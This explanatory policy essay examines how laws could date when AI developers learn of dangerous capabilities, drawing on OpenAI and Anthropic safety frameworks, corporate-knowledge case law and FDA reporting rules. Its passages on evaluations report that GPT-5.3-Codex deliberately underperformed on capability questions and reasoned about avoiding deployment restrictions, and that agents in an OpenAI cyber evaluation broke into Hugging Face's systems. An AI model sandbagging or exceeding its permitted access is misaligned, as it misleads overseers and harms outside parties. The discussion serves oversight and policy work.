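# Timestamped records of when AI developers learned of dangerous model capabilities

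## What such a record is and why the date matters

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, test those models for dangerous capabilities. These are abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack unaided. A discovery record is a dated entry that records what evidence of such a capability a developer saw, who saw it and when. A legislature could require developers to write these entries when they see the evidence, in a form they cannot later alter. Laws in California, New York and Illinois already require developers to report certain serious incidents. A duty to keep discovery records would begin earlier, at the first evidence of a dangerous capability, even if nothing has gone wrong.

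Dating a discovery is harder than recording a test result, because a large company learns of a dangerous capability in stages. A result may sit in a log for days before an engineer reads it, and a committee may take weeks more to agree on what it means. Deadlines and findings of fault require a single date, and the choice of date can determine whether the company broke the law.

### How developers find dangerous capabilities

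Developers can only partly predict what abilities a model will gain from training, so they look for them, mainly through evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. The simplest kind is an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by software. Expert assessments take more work but come closer to testing the real danger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes both kinds of test on a model the company had not yet released. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the training data, so it built a second set from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In sessions led by experts, it also built a full attack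 on a hardened browser, escaping the browser's protections and running commands on the underlying machine. These later results were stronger evidence of Astra's abilities than its perfect benchmark score.

A low score can mislead too, because a test may not bring out all of a model's ability. The score depends on elicitation, the effort to get the model's best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Anthropic (2026) concedes in the version history of its safety policy that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it thought the risk of a large underestimate was low. In the same review, Anthropic found that one round of tests had finished three days late. It then lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six to avoid rushed work. An ability that arises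 just after one round could in principle go unseen until the next.

Evidence also comes from outside scheduled tests. Red-teamers, specialists who try to provoke a model into misuse, attack it by hand and with software. A developer's staff may also use a new model well before customers do. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which employees used widely during the later stages of its development. Outside testers examine some models as well. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes an arrangement under which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce work inside the company. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), monitoring software checks Astra's written reasoning during training and testing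 and alerts a security team to risky actions. Sometimes an accident reveals a capability, as when agents running a cyber evaluation at OpenAI in July 2026 broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

So the first person to see the evidence may be a test engineer, a contractor, a programmer using the model for ordinary work or a security analyst on the night shift. Whether the finding then reaches anyone with authority depends on the company's internal channels. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was still rolling out a new internal channel for safety issues in September 2026.

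### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

Many developers have set out in advance what they will do with such findings. Anthropic began the practice in September 2023 with a policy that defined capability levels and tied each to safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company promised to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. By December 2025, twelve companies had published broadly similar frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that nine of the twelve frameworks set capability thresholds, the points at which a model's abilities call for stronger protection. Nine specified when or how often the company would run evaluations, but only seven committed the company to bringing out a model's full abilities during those evaluations.

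OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

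Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels, because a model might otherwise pass a critical level between two assessments. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google examines it more closely and draws up a response plan. If Google concludes that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, it "aims" to share information with the appropriate authorities, but the framework sets no deadline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. These risks are sabotage by the model itself and the automation of research.

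Both commitments start from a judgement that the company makes about itself. Anthropic's 30 days begin only when it "determines" something, and that is getting harder to do. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research now required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Even a company acting in good faith can take a long time to decide.

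### Five dates

The relevant dates can be weeks apart, as an invented example shows. A developer called Tarn is training a model, Tarn 4, and saves a checkpoint, or copy, every week. The 2 March checkpoint can write working attacks on well-protected software, which the 23 February checkpoint could not do, but nobody knows this yet. On 9 March an automated benchmark runs overnight on the newer checkpoint. The log records that the model solved 14 of 20 attack tasks, but the staff dashboard displays only an average over several hundred tests of all kinds. On 20 March an engineer investigating an unrelated fault opens the log, sees the result and tells her team lead. On 27 March Tarn gives a few business customers early access to the model. On 3 April, after experts have repeated the tests, Tarn's safety committee decides that the model meets the company's threshold for cyberattacks. Tarn tells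 the government on 17 April.

| Date | In the example | How anyone could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Origin date: the ability arises in the model | Between 23 February and 2 March | By retesting saved checkpoints |
| Log date: a log first holds evidence of it | 9 March | From the machine's timestamp |
| Sighting date: a person first sees that evidence | 20 March | From messages, access logs and testimony |
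| Decision date: the company formally decides that the model meets the threshold | 3 April | From the committee's minutes |
| Disclosure date: outsiders learn of it | 17 April | From the report and its receipt |

The origin date is always an estimate, and better elicitation might move it to an earlier checkpoint that seemed harmless. The log date, 9 March, is exact, but nobody at Tarn knew about the capability that day. The sighting date is closest to what people ordinarily mean by learning something, although the engineer may not have understood what she was looking at. Tarn controls the decision date because it sets the committee's calendar. There can be several disclosure dates if a company tells its outside testers, the government and the public on different days. The discovery date is the day on which the law treats the developer as having learned of the capability. It must be chosen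 from these dates, and in practice the options are the log, sighting and decision dates.

Astra is a real case over a shorter span. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that evaluations "over the past few days", together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude "last night" that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. So the sighting came on an unstated day shortly before the decision on 6 August, and the disclosure followed on 7 August. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence". On 1 September, OpenAI announced that Astra did meet the threshold, without giving the day it reached that view.

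OpenAI notified the public quickly, one day after concluding that the model "meets" the threshold, but it had decided up to 26 days earlier that it "cannot rule out" that the model did. It tightened security and paused some internal work because of that earlier decision. If the law had required a report only after a finding that the model meets the threshold, OpenAI could lawfully have kept quiet for most of August.

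### What the date is for

The most direct use of the date is to start a reporting clock, the time a law allows between a triggering fact and the report to an authority. Suppose Tarn had fifteen days. With no change in its conduct, its 17 April report would be a day early if the clock started on the decision date, 13 days late if it started on the sighting date, and 24 days late if it started on the log date.

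A date can also help prove fault after someone has been harmed. If criminals used Tarn 4 to attack a hospital on 30 March, a court would want to know what Tarn knew when it gave customers access on 27 March. The decision date would show that Tarn had not yet found the model dangerous, but the sighting date would show that its own engineer had seen the evidence a week before the release. The court could also use the log date to consider whether Tarn should have looked sooner. Without a record from the time, the court would have to rely on people's memories and whatever messages had survived.

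Third, governments can use the dates to estimate how much warning they can expect, and to learn whether delays come from unread logs or slow committees. This need not involve blaming anyone. In the example, the evidence stayed inside the company for 39 days after it reached the log, and for 28 days after a person saw it. An authority would need such intervals from many findings at several companies, because one interval reveals little. This information matters most for models that have not reached the market. Charnock and colleagues argue that policymakers can see little of how companies use models internally, even though some of these models already do research or generate training data for their successors. The intervals are comparable only if every company dates the same event, which is a reason to record several of the dates rather than one.

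### What a record would hold

A usable record can be short. For Tarn it might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Tarn 4, checkpoint of 2 March |
| Test | Automated attack-writing benchmark, 20 tasks, ten attempts each, with tools for running code and with refusals switched off |
| Result | 14 of 20 solved, against 3 of 20 for the checkpoint of 23 February; log written on 9 March at 02:15 |
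| Who saw it | Evaluation engineer, 20 March, 16:40 |
| Who was told | Team lead, 20 March; head of safety, 23 March; safety committee, 24 March |
| What was decided | 24 March: repeat the tests with experts. 3 April: threshold met, under version 2 of the framework |

The test field has to describe the elicitation, since 14 of 20 after ten attempts means something different from 14 of 20 after one. The result field should give a score and point to the stored transcript without reproducing the attack, because a file full of working attacks would be worth stealing. The engineer can fill in the upper rows on 20 March. Tarn should add the rest as new dated entries when it becomes known, and leave the old entries unchanged.

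The record should include the framework's version number because thresholds change, and someone reading the record two years later needs to know which rule the committee was applying. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, one of which revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold.

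A discovery record holds a single observation, including one that the company later explains away. It is narrower than a safety case, which is a company's structured argument that a system's risks are acceptable. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success at tasks.

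### Earlier reporting schemes

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that introduced into US policy the idea that developers should report capabilities to government, and not only accidents. Developers of powerful models had to give the federal government information about the models' training, who owned and held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of red-team tests. The requirement applied at first to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

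While the order was in force, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that it did not specify what the reports must contain or what form they should take. The paper, by researchers from universities, policy institutes and Google DeepMind, tried to fill that gap. Existing collections such as the AI Incident Database, with more than 2,000 reports, covered tangible harms from systems already in use but left out near misses and anticipated risks. The paper proposed that developers also report evidence of dangerous capabilities, along with evaluation results and the code and data behind them. For cybersecurity, that meant evidence that a model could find and exploit flaws, write malware or copy itself. For biology, it included how much a model improved on existing tools and what extra software and fine-tuning the testers had used.

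Most fields in the Tarn record have a counterpart in those lists, but the hour at which someone first saw the result does not. The proposal was mainly about who should receive what. Details of training would go only to government, while information on risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that also reported. The proposal allowed for both voluntary and compulsory versions. For the compulsory one, Kolt and colleagues suggested legal protection for companies that report, because a duty to disclose test results might deter some from testing rigorously.

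They left open when a developer should report. The deadline could be set a number of days or weeks before or after a model's release, the date of which is public. Or it could be counted from when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk, which, they warned, "may be harder to define".

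## What counts as learning that a model is dangerous

If a reporting deadline runs from when a developer learns of a dangerous capability, the law must define which event counts as learning. It could use any of four, which usually occur in this order: an employee sees a signal, the facts come to support a reasonable belief that the model is dangerous, somebody tells a responsible officer, and a committee formally decides. At Tarn, the invented developer whose model solved 14 of 20 attack tasks, the engineer saw the log on 20 March, the head of safety heard about it on 23 March, and the safety committee decided on 3 April. Lawyers could argue at length about when the facts first supported a reasonable belief.

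### Who gains from each trigger

Starting the clock when any employee sees a signal gives the authorities, and anyone the model might harm, the longest warning, but it is hard on the developer. Test staff often see odd results, many of them caused by broken tests or leaked answers. The developer would have to report every odd result or risk a penalty for each one it ignored, and would have a reason to let fewer people look at results.

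Software may soon do much of the work of checking logs. In August 2026 OpenAI described a monitoring system that pages its safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The system detects dangerous actions, not capabilities, but similar alerts on test results could cut the gap between the log date and the sighting date from days to minutes.

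Under a reasonable-belief trigger, a developer counts as having learned that a model is dangerous when a competent person would have concluded so from the evidence in hand, regardless of what its staff thought. This helps regulators and injured people because the company cannot delay the date by declining to reach a conclusion. It is also better for the developer than the any-employee rule, since one strange result need not be enough. But the date won't appear in any record, so a regulator or judge has to set it afterwards. If criminals used the model in April, ambiguous evidence from March can then look obvious.

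If a developer counts as learning of a danger when a responsible officer is told, the date is clear, usually that of an email or a meeting. This rule benefits junior staff because their responsibility ends once they pass the finding on. It also benefits executives if they control how findings reach them, because they can delay that date. A head of safety who takes reports only at a monthly meeting could learn of a finding weeks after staff do. A law could limit this delay by naming the post and requiring staff to report to it within a day or two.

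Dating knowledge from the committee's decision suits the developer best, because the developer sets the committee's agenda and standard of proof. It also benefits the authority, which receives fewer reports, each with reasons. Under drug safety rules, some deadlines run from when a company receives information and others from when it makes a determination.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

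Companies know things only through people, so courts need rules for whose knowledge counts as the company's. Actual knowledge is what those people knew, while constructive knowledge is what the law treats the company as knowing because it should have known. American courts have developed these rules in cases about banking, government contracts, securities and patents. If a new AI law did not define the knowledge it requires, judges would probably borrow from these cases.

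The broadest rule comes from *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer handed a single teller several cheques totalling more than $10,000 and left with the cash. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions above that amount, but it did not report these. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew whatever any employee had learned within the scope of the job. She added that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what all its employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both.

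The bank objected that this instruction invited the jury to convict it for poor internal communications. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the instruction, reasoning that large companies divide knowledge among their staff and could otherwise escape responsibility for what they collectively knew. The jury may not have needed to combine what different employees knew, since there was evidence that two head tellers knew about both the withdrawals and the duty to report.

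Adding employees' knowledge together could matter a great deal at an AI developer. A tester might know that a model solved 15 of 20 tasks, a security specialist might know that the tasks closely resemble attacks on well-protected systems, and a policy manager might know the company's threshold. None of them alone knows that the model has crossed the threshold, but the company knows it under the *Bank of New England* instruction.

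Other courts have refused to go that far. The D.C. Circuit (2010) threw out a jury's verdict that SAIC, a government contractor, had knowingly submitted false claims for payment. SAIC had advised the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission on recycling contaminated material while doing business with companies that had an interest in the subject. The trial judge had told jurors to combine the knowledge of all employees into "one collective pool of information". The appeals court agreed with an earlier court that pooling would let a plaintiff prove knowledge by "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge" from people who had never spoken to one another. A company could then be liable for fraud even if it had taken reasonable steps to find conflicts of interest and no individual had understood that there was one.

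Companies that keep their staff apart can still be liable under the D.C. Circuit's ruling. If a plaintiff proves that a contractor's structure prevented it from learning the truth, the jury may find deliberate ignorance or reckless disregard, which the statute treats as knowledge. The court also noted that in *Bank of New England* the wrongful intent still had to come from particular employees. Its objection to pooling employees' knowledge is strongest where the law punishes fraud, with triple damages. Starting a reporting clock requires only knowledge of a fact, so pooling seems easier to defend there, at least if the penalty for a late report isn't severe.

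Securities cases raise the related question of whose knowledge counts against a company that publishes a false statement. Simpson Thacher's *Sixth Circuit Adopts a Middle Ground Formulation* (2014) recounts that the judges in a case about the company Omnicare asked how senior that person must be. According to the law firm Miller Canfield, the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits look to the individual officials behind the statement rather than to what all employees collectively knew. The Sixth Circuit had earlier leaned toward counting collective knowledge. According to Orrick's *Circuits Split on When to Impute Employees’ Knowledge to Corporation*, the Omnicare judges worried that a company might be liable because a low-level employee, perhaps in another country, knew the statement was false. They chose a middle course, counting the knowledge of the person who made the statement, people who supplied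 information for it or approved it, and senior managers who tolerated it. In the Sixth Circuit, a test engineer's knowledge of a result that contradicts a developer's reassuring safety report would count if she had supplied data for the report, but probably not if she had no part in it.

A company might also deliberately avoid learning that its model is dangerous. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this kind of avoidance, called wilful blindness, in *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011). Pentalpha had copied a deep fryer made by its competitor SEB, choosing a model sold overseas, which its chief executive knew would not usually carry American patent markings. It then asked a lawyer whether it was free to sell its fryer, without mentioning that the design was a copy. The Court held that a jury could treat this as knowledge of the patent. A wilfully blind defendant believes there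 is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. A reckless defendant merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, and a negligent one should have known of the risk but did not. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a statute by analogy. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the standard could reach all federal crimes that require knowledge.

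The test would cover a manager who strongly suspects that a model can write working attacks and cancels the evaluation that would confirm it. A developer that sincerely expects little from its model and tests it badly would fall outside the test, so a law would have to rely on constructive knowledge, meaning what the developer should have known, to cover that case.

### How better testing moves the dates

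Suppose Tarn treats its next model, Tarn 5, as dangerous if its true success rate on a certain kind of attack task is above 50%. The true rate is the one Tarn would find with unlimited tasks and the best elicitation available. Tarn tests one unchanged copy of the model three times, with 20 new tasks each time. On 1 June the model works without tools and solves 8. On 15 June it can run code and solves 11. On 6 July the testers also allow it more time and restart it whenever it gives up, and it solves 15. An engineer reads each result the same day. She tells the head of safety on 17 June, and the committee decides on 13 July that the model meets the threshold.

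We can estimate the strength of the evidence at each stage by taking each round alone and treating every success rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the test (a uniform prior). After 8 successes in 20 tasks, the chance that the true rate is above 50% is about 0.19. This equals the chance of getting 8 or fewer heads in 21 tosses of a fair coin, which happens in 401,930 of the 2,097,152 possible sequences. The same method gives about 0.67 for 11 successes and 0.99 for 15. Each figure describes the success rate under that round's method, so the 0.19 understates the chance that the model would pass with good tools.

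| Trigger | Date in the example | Date if Tarn had used the July method on 1 June, with the same 15 successes |
|---|---|---|
| Any employee sees a signal | 1 June | 1 June |
| Reasonable belief, meaning more likely than not | 15 June | 1 June |
| Reasonable belief, meaning at least 95% likely | 6 July | 1 June |
| Somebody tells the head of safety | 17 June | 3 June |
| The committee decides | 13 July | 8 June |

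If Tarn had fifteen days to report, its deadline would be 16 June under the any-employee rule and 28 July under the committee rule. The triggers can also occur out of their usual order. If reasonable belief means 95% confidence, that trigger occurs 19 days after the head of safety hears about the problem.

The reasonable-belief date depends on the prior as well as the chosen level of confidence. Suppose Tarn's previous model had solved 3 of 20 similar tasks, and a sceptic on the committee gave that result the same weight as the new one. The sceptic would put the chance at only 0.03 after the second round and 0.27 after the third. That would be a poor way to judge a new model, but a company that wanted to wait could plausibly defend it. A law based on reasonable belief would work better if developers had to record their method of calculation before they saw any results.

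Weak elicitation delays every date in the middle column except the first. If Tarn had used its July method on 1 June, the committee would have decided 35 days earlier. The any-employee date stays at 1 June only because 8 successes seemed worth noticing. If the testers had left the model's refusals switched on in June and it had solved 3 tasks, the calculated chance would have been below one in a thousand. Nobody would then have seen a signal until 15 June, and even a completely honest record would show Tarn learning late.

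Wilful blindness covers only part of this. If the head of safety had cancelled the third round because the second suggested an unwelcome answer, a court might find that both parts of the test were met, though the Supreme Court did not say how high the probability must be. It would be much harder to challenge a decision to cancel after the first round, when the chance was 0.19, or to cancel at any stage to save money. The reasonable-belief trigger does not help either, because it depends only on evidence the company already has. A rule of constructive knowledge could move the date back to 1 June, but someone would have to prove that competent developers were using the July method by then.

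The standard for competent testing keeps changing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes several ways to draw out more of a model's abilities. Irregular, an outside security lab, gave this coding model up to 1,000 turns on each challenge and restarted it when it stopped early, often because it had given up or asked for hints despite instructions not to. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results after more than 50 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and tens of hours of analysis.

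When OpenAI uses biology tests to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that a cautious model does not appear incapable. But a model may also give wrong answers on purpose, which neither counting refusals nor running longer tests would reliably detect. Apollo Research reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities in fields such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment.

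### When a developer cannot rule a capability out

After the first round, Tarn could not honestly have called its model either safe or dangerous. At 95% confidence, 6 or fewer successes would rule the capability out, 14 or more would establish it, and anything from 7 to 13 would leave the question open. With 200 tasks, the open range would narrow to between 89 and 111 successes, but a larger test with poor elicitation would only measure the wrong thing more precisely. Developers have begun to announce formal findings about models in this middle range.

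In May 2025, Anthropic applied a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4. Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic, the policy also required them if the company had "not yet determined" that a model was sufficiently far below that level of capability.

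Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and that some outside red-teamers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 safeguards, but it applied them anyway and said it might lift them after more testing. It also observed that determining a model's status takes longer as models get closer to a threshold, which means that the slowest decisions will tend to concern the models that matter most.

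Anthropic had decided after its previous launch to give its next, most advanced model stronger safeguards, whether or not it had established a need for them, because it wanted practice with them before it had to rely on them. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the date such safeguards began as the date the company learned of a danger. If a court took the decision to add safeguards as proof of knowledge, it would date Anthropic's discovery to before the evidence existed, and other companies would learn to delay precautions.

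"Cannot rule out" is also a flawed trigger because it describes every untested model. Under the uniform prior, the chance that Tarn 5 passes its threshold is 0.5 before the first round and lower afterward. A law would have to tie the phrase to an event on a particular day, such as a test score reaching a level fixed in advance.

OpenAI had judged two earlier coding models to be below High, the lower of its two capability thresholds, in cybersecurity. When it assessed one of them, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it added that it expected models to cross that threshold in the near future. In February 2026, it assessed GPT-5.3-Codex using what it called "canary thresholds", which were minimum scores on three benchmarks covering hacking puzzles, flaws in web applications and attacks on simulated networks. A model had to pass all three to count as High, but passing did not prove that it had that level of capability,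 partly because the simulated networks were less well defended than a hardened real target.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three canary thresholds. Its puzzle score matched its predecessor's and its web score rose only from 87% to 90%, but it solved 80% of network scenarios, up from 53%. However, it solved none of the challenges in one of Irregular's tests of multi-stage attacks. OpenAI concluded that it had no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, and applied the safeguards for High. The thresholds are useful for dating when a developer learned of a capability, because an outsider with access to the logs could check which day the model passed the last one.

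OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a firmer claim in public. Fortune (2026) quoted him calling the model the first that "hits" High for cybersecurity. The same article quoted the company's statement that it lacked definitive evidence that the model could fully automate cyberattacks.

Within days the rating became a legal dispute. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, which California law now required it to follow. The group argued that a High rating in cybersecurity required safeguards against the model acting deceptively or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before release. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It conceded that its framework was ambiguous, but said it had meant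 to require those safeguards only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, meaning it could work independently over long periods. Proxy tests and expert judgement, including that of its Safety Advisory Group, had found no such autonomy.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked this autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. The California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

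OpenAI handled two uncertain abilities in opposite ways. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of ability. It admitted that it had no robust evaluation for autonomy, yet proceeded as though the model lacked that ability. It had some evidence for that view, and leading a benchmark does not prove that a model can work alone for long periods. But if OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would have had difficulty avoiding the extra safeguards. An entry in a discovery record would need to state the standard of proof for each ability separately.

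OpenAI made the same kind of provisional finding about Astra in August 2026, one threshold higher, and followed it with a firm finding on 1 September. Press coverage did not keep the two findings distinct. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, wrote on 25 August that OpenAI had said Astra "hit" a critical safety threshold. Anyone dating the firm finding from news coverage would place it at least a week too early.

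The provisional finding led OpenAI to require monitoring whenever anyone ran Astra with tools, not only in training and evaluation. The date of that finding is slightly unclear. On 7 August OpenAI said it had reached its conclusion "last night", but its 18 August post dates the determination to 7 August. The committee may have met past midnight, or the post may give the date of the announcement. With a 24-hour reporting deadline, the difference could determine whether a report was late, though it would hardly matter with a fifteen-day deadline.

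A developer could avoid most of this confusion by recording two dates, the day it found that it could not rule out a capability and the day it confirmed or withdrew that finding. For Astra, the second date would be 1 September, or earlier if OpenAI reached its view before then. For Claude Opus 4, the second date would still have been blank when Anthropic released the model.

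## How drug makers' reporting clocks start

For decades, drug regulators have needed to know when companies learned of side effects. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires companies to report serious new ones within days, so its rules have to define when a company has learned of one. The rules differ between drugs on sale, drugs still in trials and medical devices. For a drug on sale, the clock starts when information reaches the company, but for a drug in trials it often starts only when the company decides that the information must be reported.

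### A report on a marketed drug

For drugs on sale, section 314.80 of title 21 of the federal regulations (eCFR, *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*) gives a company 15 calendar days to report a reaction that is both serious and unexpected, counted from when it first receives the information. A reaction is serious if, for example, the patient dies, is hospitalized or suffers lasting disability. It is unexpected if the drug's label does not list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer version. The company must report the reaction even if it does not believe the drug caused it.

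FDA's *Postmarketing Adverse Event Reporting Compliance Program* lists four elements that a valid report needs: an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspect drug, and an adverse event or death.

Suppose a doctor telephones Brannock, an invented drug company, on Monday 1 June 2026. Her patient took Brannock's tablets for three weeks and is now in hospital with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. The operator gets all four facts during the call, so 1 June is day zero and the report is due by 16 June. On 3 June the safety staff classify the case as serious, because the patient is in hospital, and unexpected, because the label mentions only raised liver enzymes (the regulation uses almost the same example). Brannock files on 12 June and gives 1 June as the date it received the report. On 24 June the hospital sends a biopsy result, which starts another 15 days, so Brannock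 must file a follow-up by 9 July. If the hospital had refused to send anything, Brannock would have had to keep a record of its attempts to get more information.

Delay inside Brannock does not move the deadline. If the operator had left her note in a tray until 10 June, the report would still have been due on 16 June. But the deadline can be later if a distributor named on the label receives the case first. The distributor may pass the case to Brannock within five calendar days instead of reporting to the FDA itself, and Brannock then has its own 15 days. If the doctor had called the distributor on 1 June, the FDA might not have heard until 21 June. The distributor must record the dates it received the case and passed it on, so an inspector can calculate the delay.

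Requiring all four facts creates a loophole. In older guidance, the FDA told companies to have all four before they considered submitting a report. If the doctor would not identify a patient, even by age or initials, Brannock could argue that it had nothing to report yet. A company that asked few questions might be able to keep making that argument for some time.

Less urgent reactions go into periodic reports, quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. For ten years, Brannock must keep records of every reaction it knows about, including raw data and letters. If it fails to keep those records or make its reports, the FDA may withdraw approval of the drug. Under the regulation, a report is not necessarily an admission that the drug caused harm. That clause does not settle what a company must tell its investors, which was the issue in *Matrixx v. Siracusano*.

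### Drugs still in trials

Before approval, a company tests its drug on people under an investigational new drug application (IND), and the regulations call the company the sponsor. Reporting at this stage requires more judgement, because the sponsor must decide whether a reaction is serious and unexpected, and whether evidence suggests that the drug caused it (section 312.32, eCFR, *IND safety reporting*). The 15 days start when the sponsor "determines" that the information qualifies for reporting.

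Read literally, that wording would let a sponsor postpone its deadline by deliberating slowly. FDA answered a question about this in the preamble to its *Investigational New Drug Safety Reporting Requirements for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2010). It wrote that for a serious and unexpected suspected reaction in a clinical trial, day zero is the day the sponsor receives the information from the clinical investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at a given site. So for a single case, determination and receipt fall on the same day.

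When a danger shows only in an analysis of many cases, a drug maker may see the evidence well before its reporting clock starts. Suppose a drug maker, Brannock, is testing an arthritis drug on elderly patients, some of whom would have heart attacks even without the drug. On 1 July a statistician finds 19 heart attacks in the treated group and 8 in an equally large comparison group. On 20 July, after checking the data, Brannock concludes that the drug may well be responsible. That conclusion starts the clock, and the report is due on 4 August, 34 days after the statistician saw the numbers. The regulation requires sponsors to review safety information "promptly" but doesn't specify how many days the review may take.

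Sponsors have less time to report deaths and life-threatening reactions, and the clock starts earlier. If such a reaction is unexpected and the drug is a suspected cause, the sponsor must report it within seven calendar days of its "initial receipt of the information". Those seven days include the time the sponsor takes to judge whether the drug is a suspected cause.

The FDA's own web summary, *IND Application Reporting*, misstates when the reporting clock starts. It gives sponsors 15 days from initial receipt of the information to report unexpected serious reactions and worrying animal studies, but the regulation counts the 15 days from when the sponsor determines that the information must be reported.

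Under the marketed-drug rule, companies again use their own judgement when a reaction occurs in a study they run on a drug already on sale. The company need not send a 15-day report unless it concludes that there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the reaction. The FDA thus lets a company filter evidence from its own research but requires it to forward what outsiders send. This distinction makes sense because studies record every medical problem among hundreds of sick people, and most of those problems are unrelated to the drug, whereas a doctor who reports a reaction usually already suspects the drug.

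### Medical devices

The device rules specify whose knowledge counts, which the drug rules leave open. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021), a manufacturer "becomes aware" when any employee acquires information that reasonably suggests a reportable event has occurred. It then has 30 calendar days to report a death, a serious injury, or a malfunction that would be likely to cause such harm if it happened again.

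A second deadline, of five working days, applies when an event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. This clock starts only when the need for action becomes known to someone who supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose job includes collecting or reporting adverse events. A repair technician who hears on 1 June that a pump stopped during surgery starts the 30-day clock, and the report is due on 1 July. If his supervisor sees on Monday 8 June that the whole product line needs a fix, the manufacturer has until Monday 15 June to report it.

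This arrangement avoids some of the problems with an any-employee trigger. The technician does not have to recognize the wider danger, because the five-day clock depends on people whose job is to see the pattern. The company also has a month to find out what the technician knows.

| Situation | What starts the clock | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketed drug: serious, unexpected reaction | The company first receives the information | 15 calendar days |
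| Trial drug: serious, unexpected suspected reaction in one patient | The investigator's information reaches the sponsor | 15 calendar days |
| Trial drug: risk found by pooling cases, or in animal or laboratory tests | The sponsor determines that the finding qualifies | 15 calendar days |
| Trial drug: unexpected fatal or life-threatening suspected reaction | The sponsor first receives the information | 7 calendar days |
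| Device: death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Any employee becomes aware | 30 calendar days |
| Device: event that needs urgent action | A supervisor or safety employee becomes aware | 5 working days |

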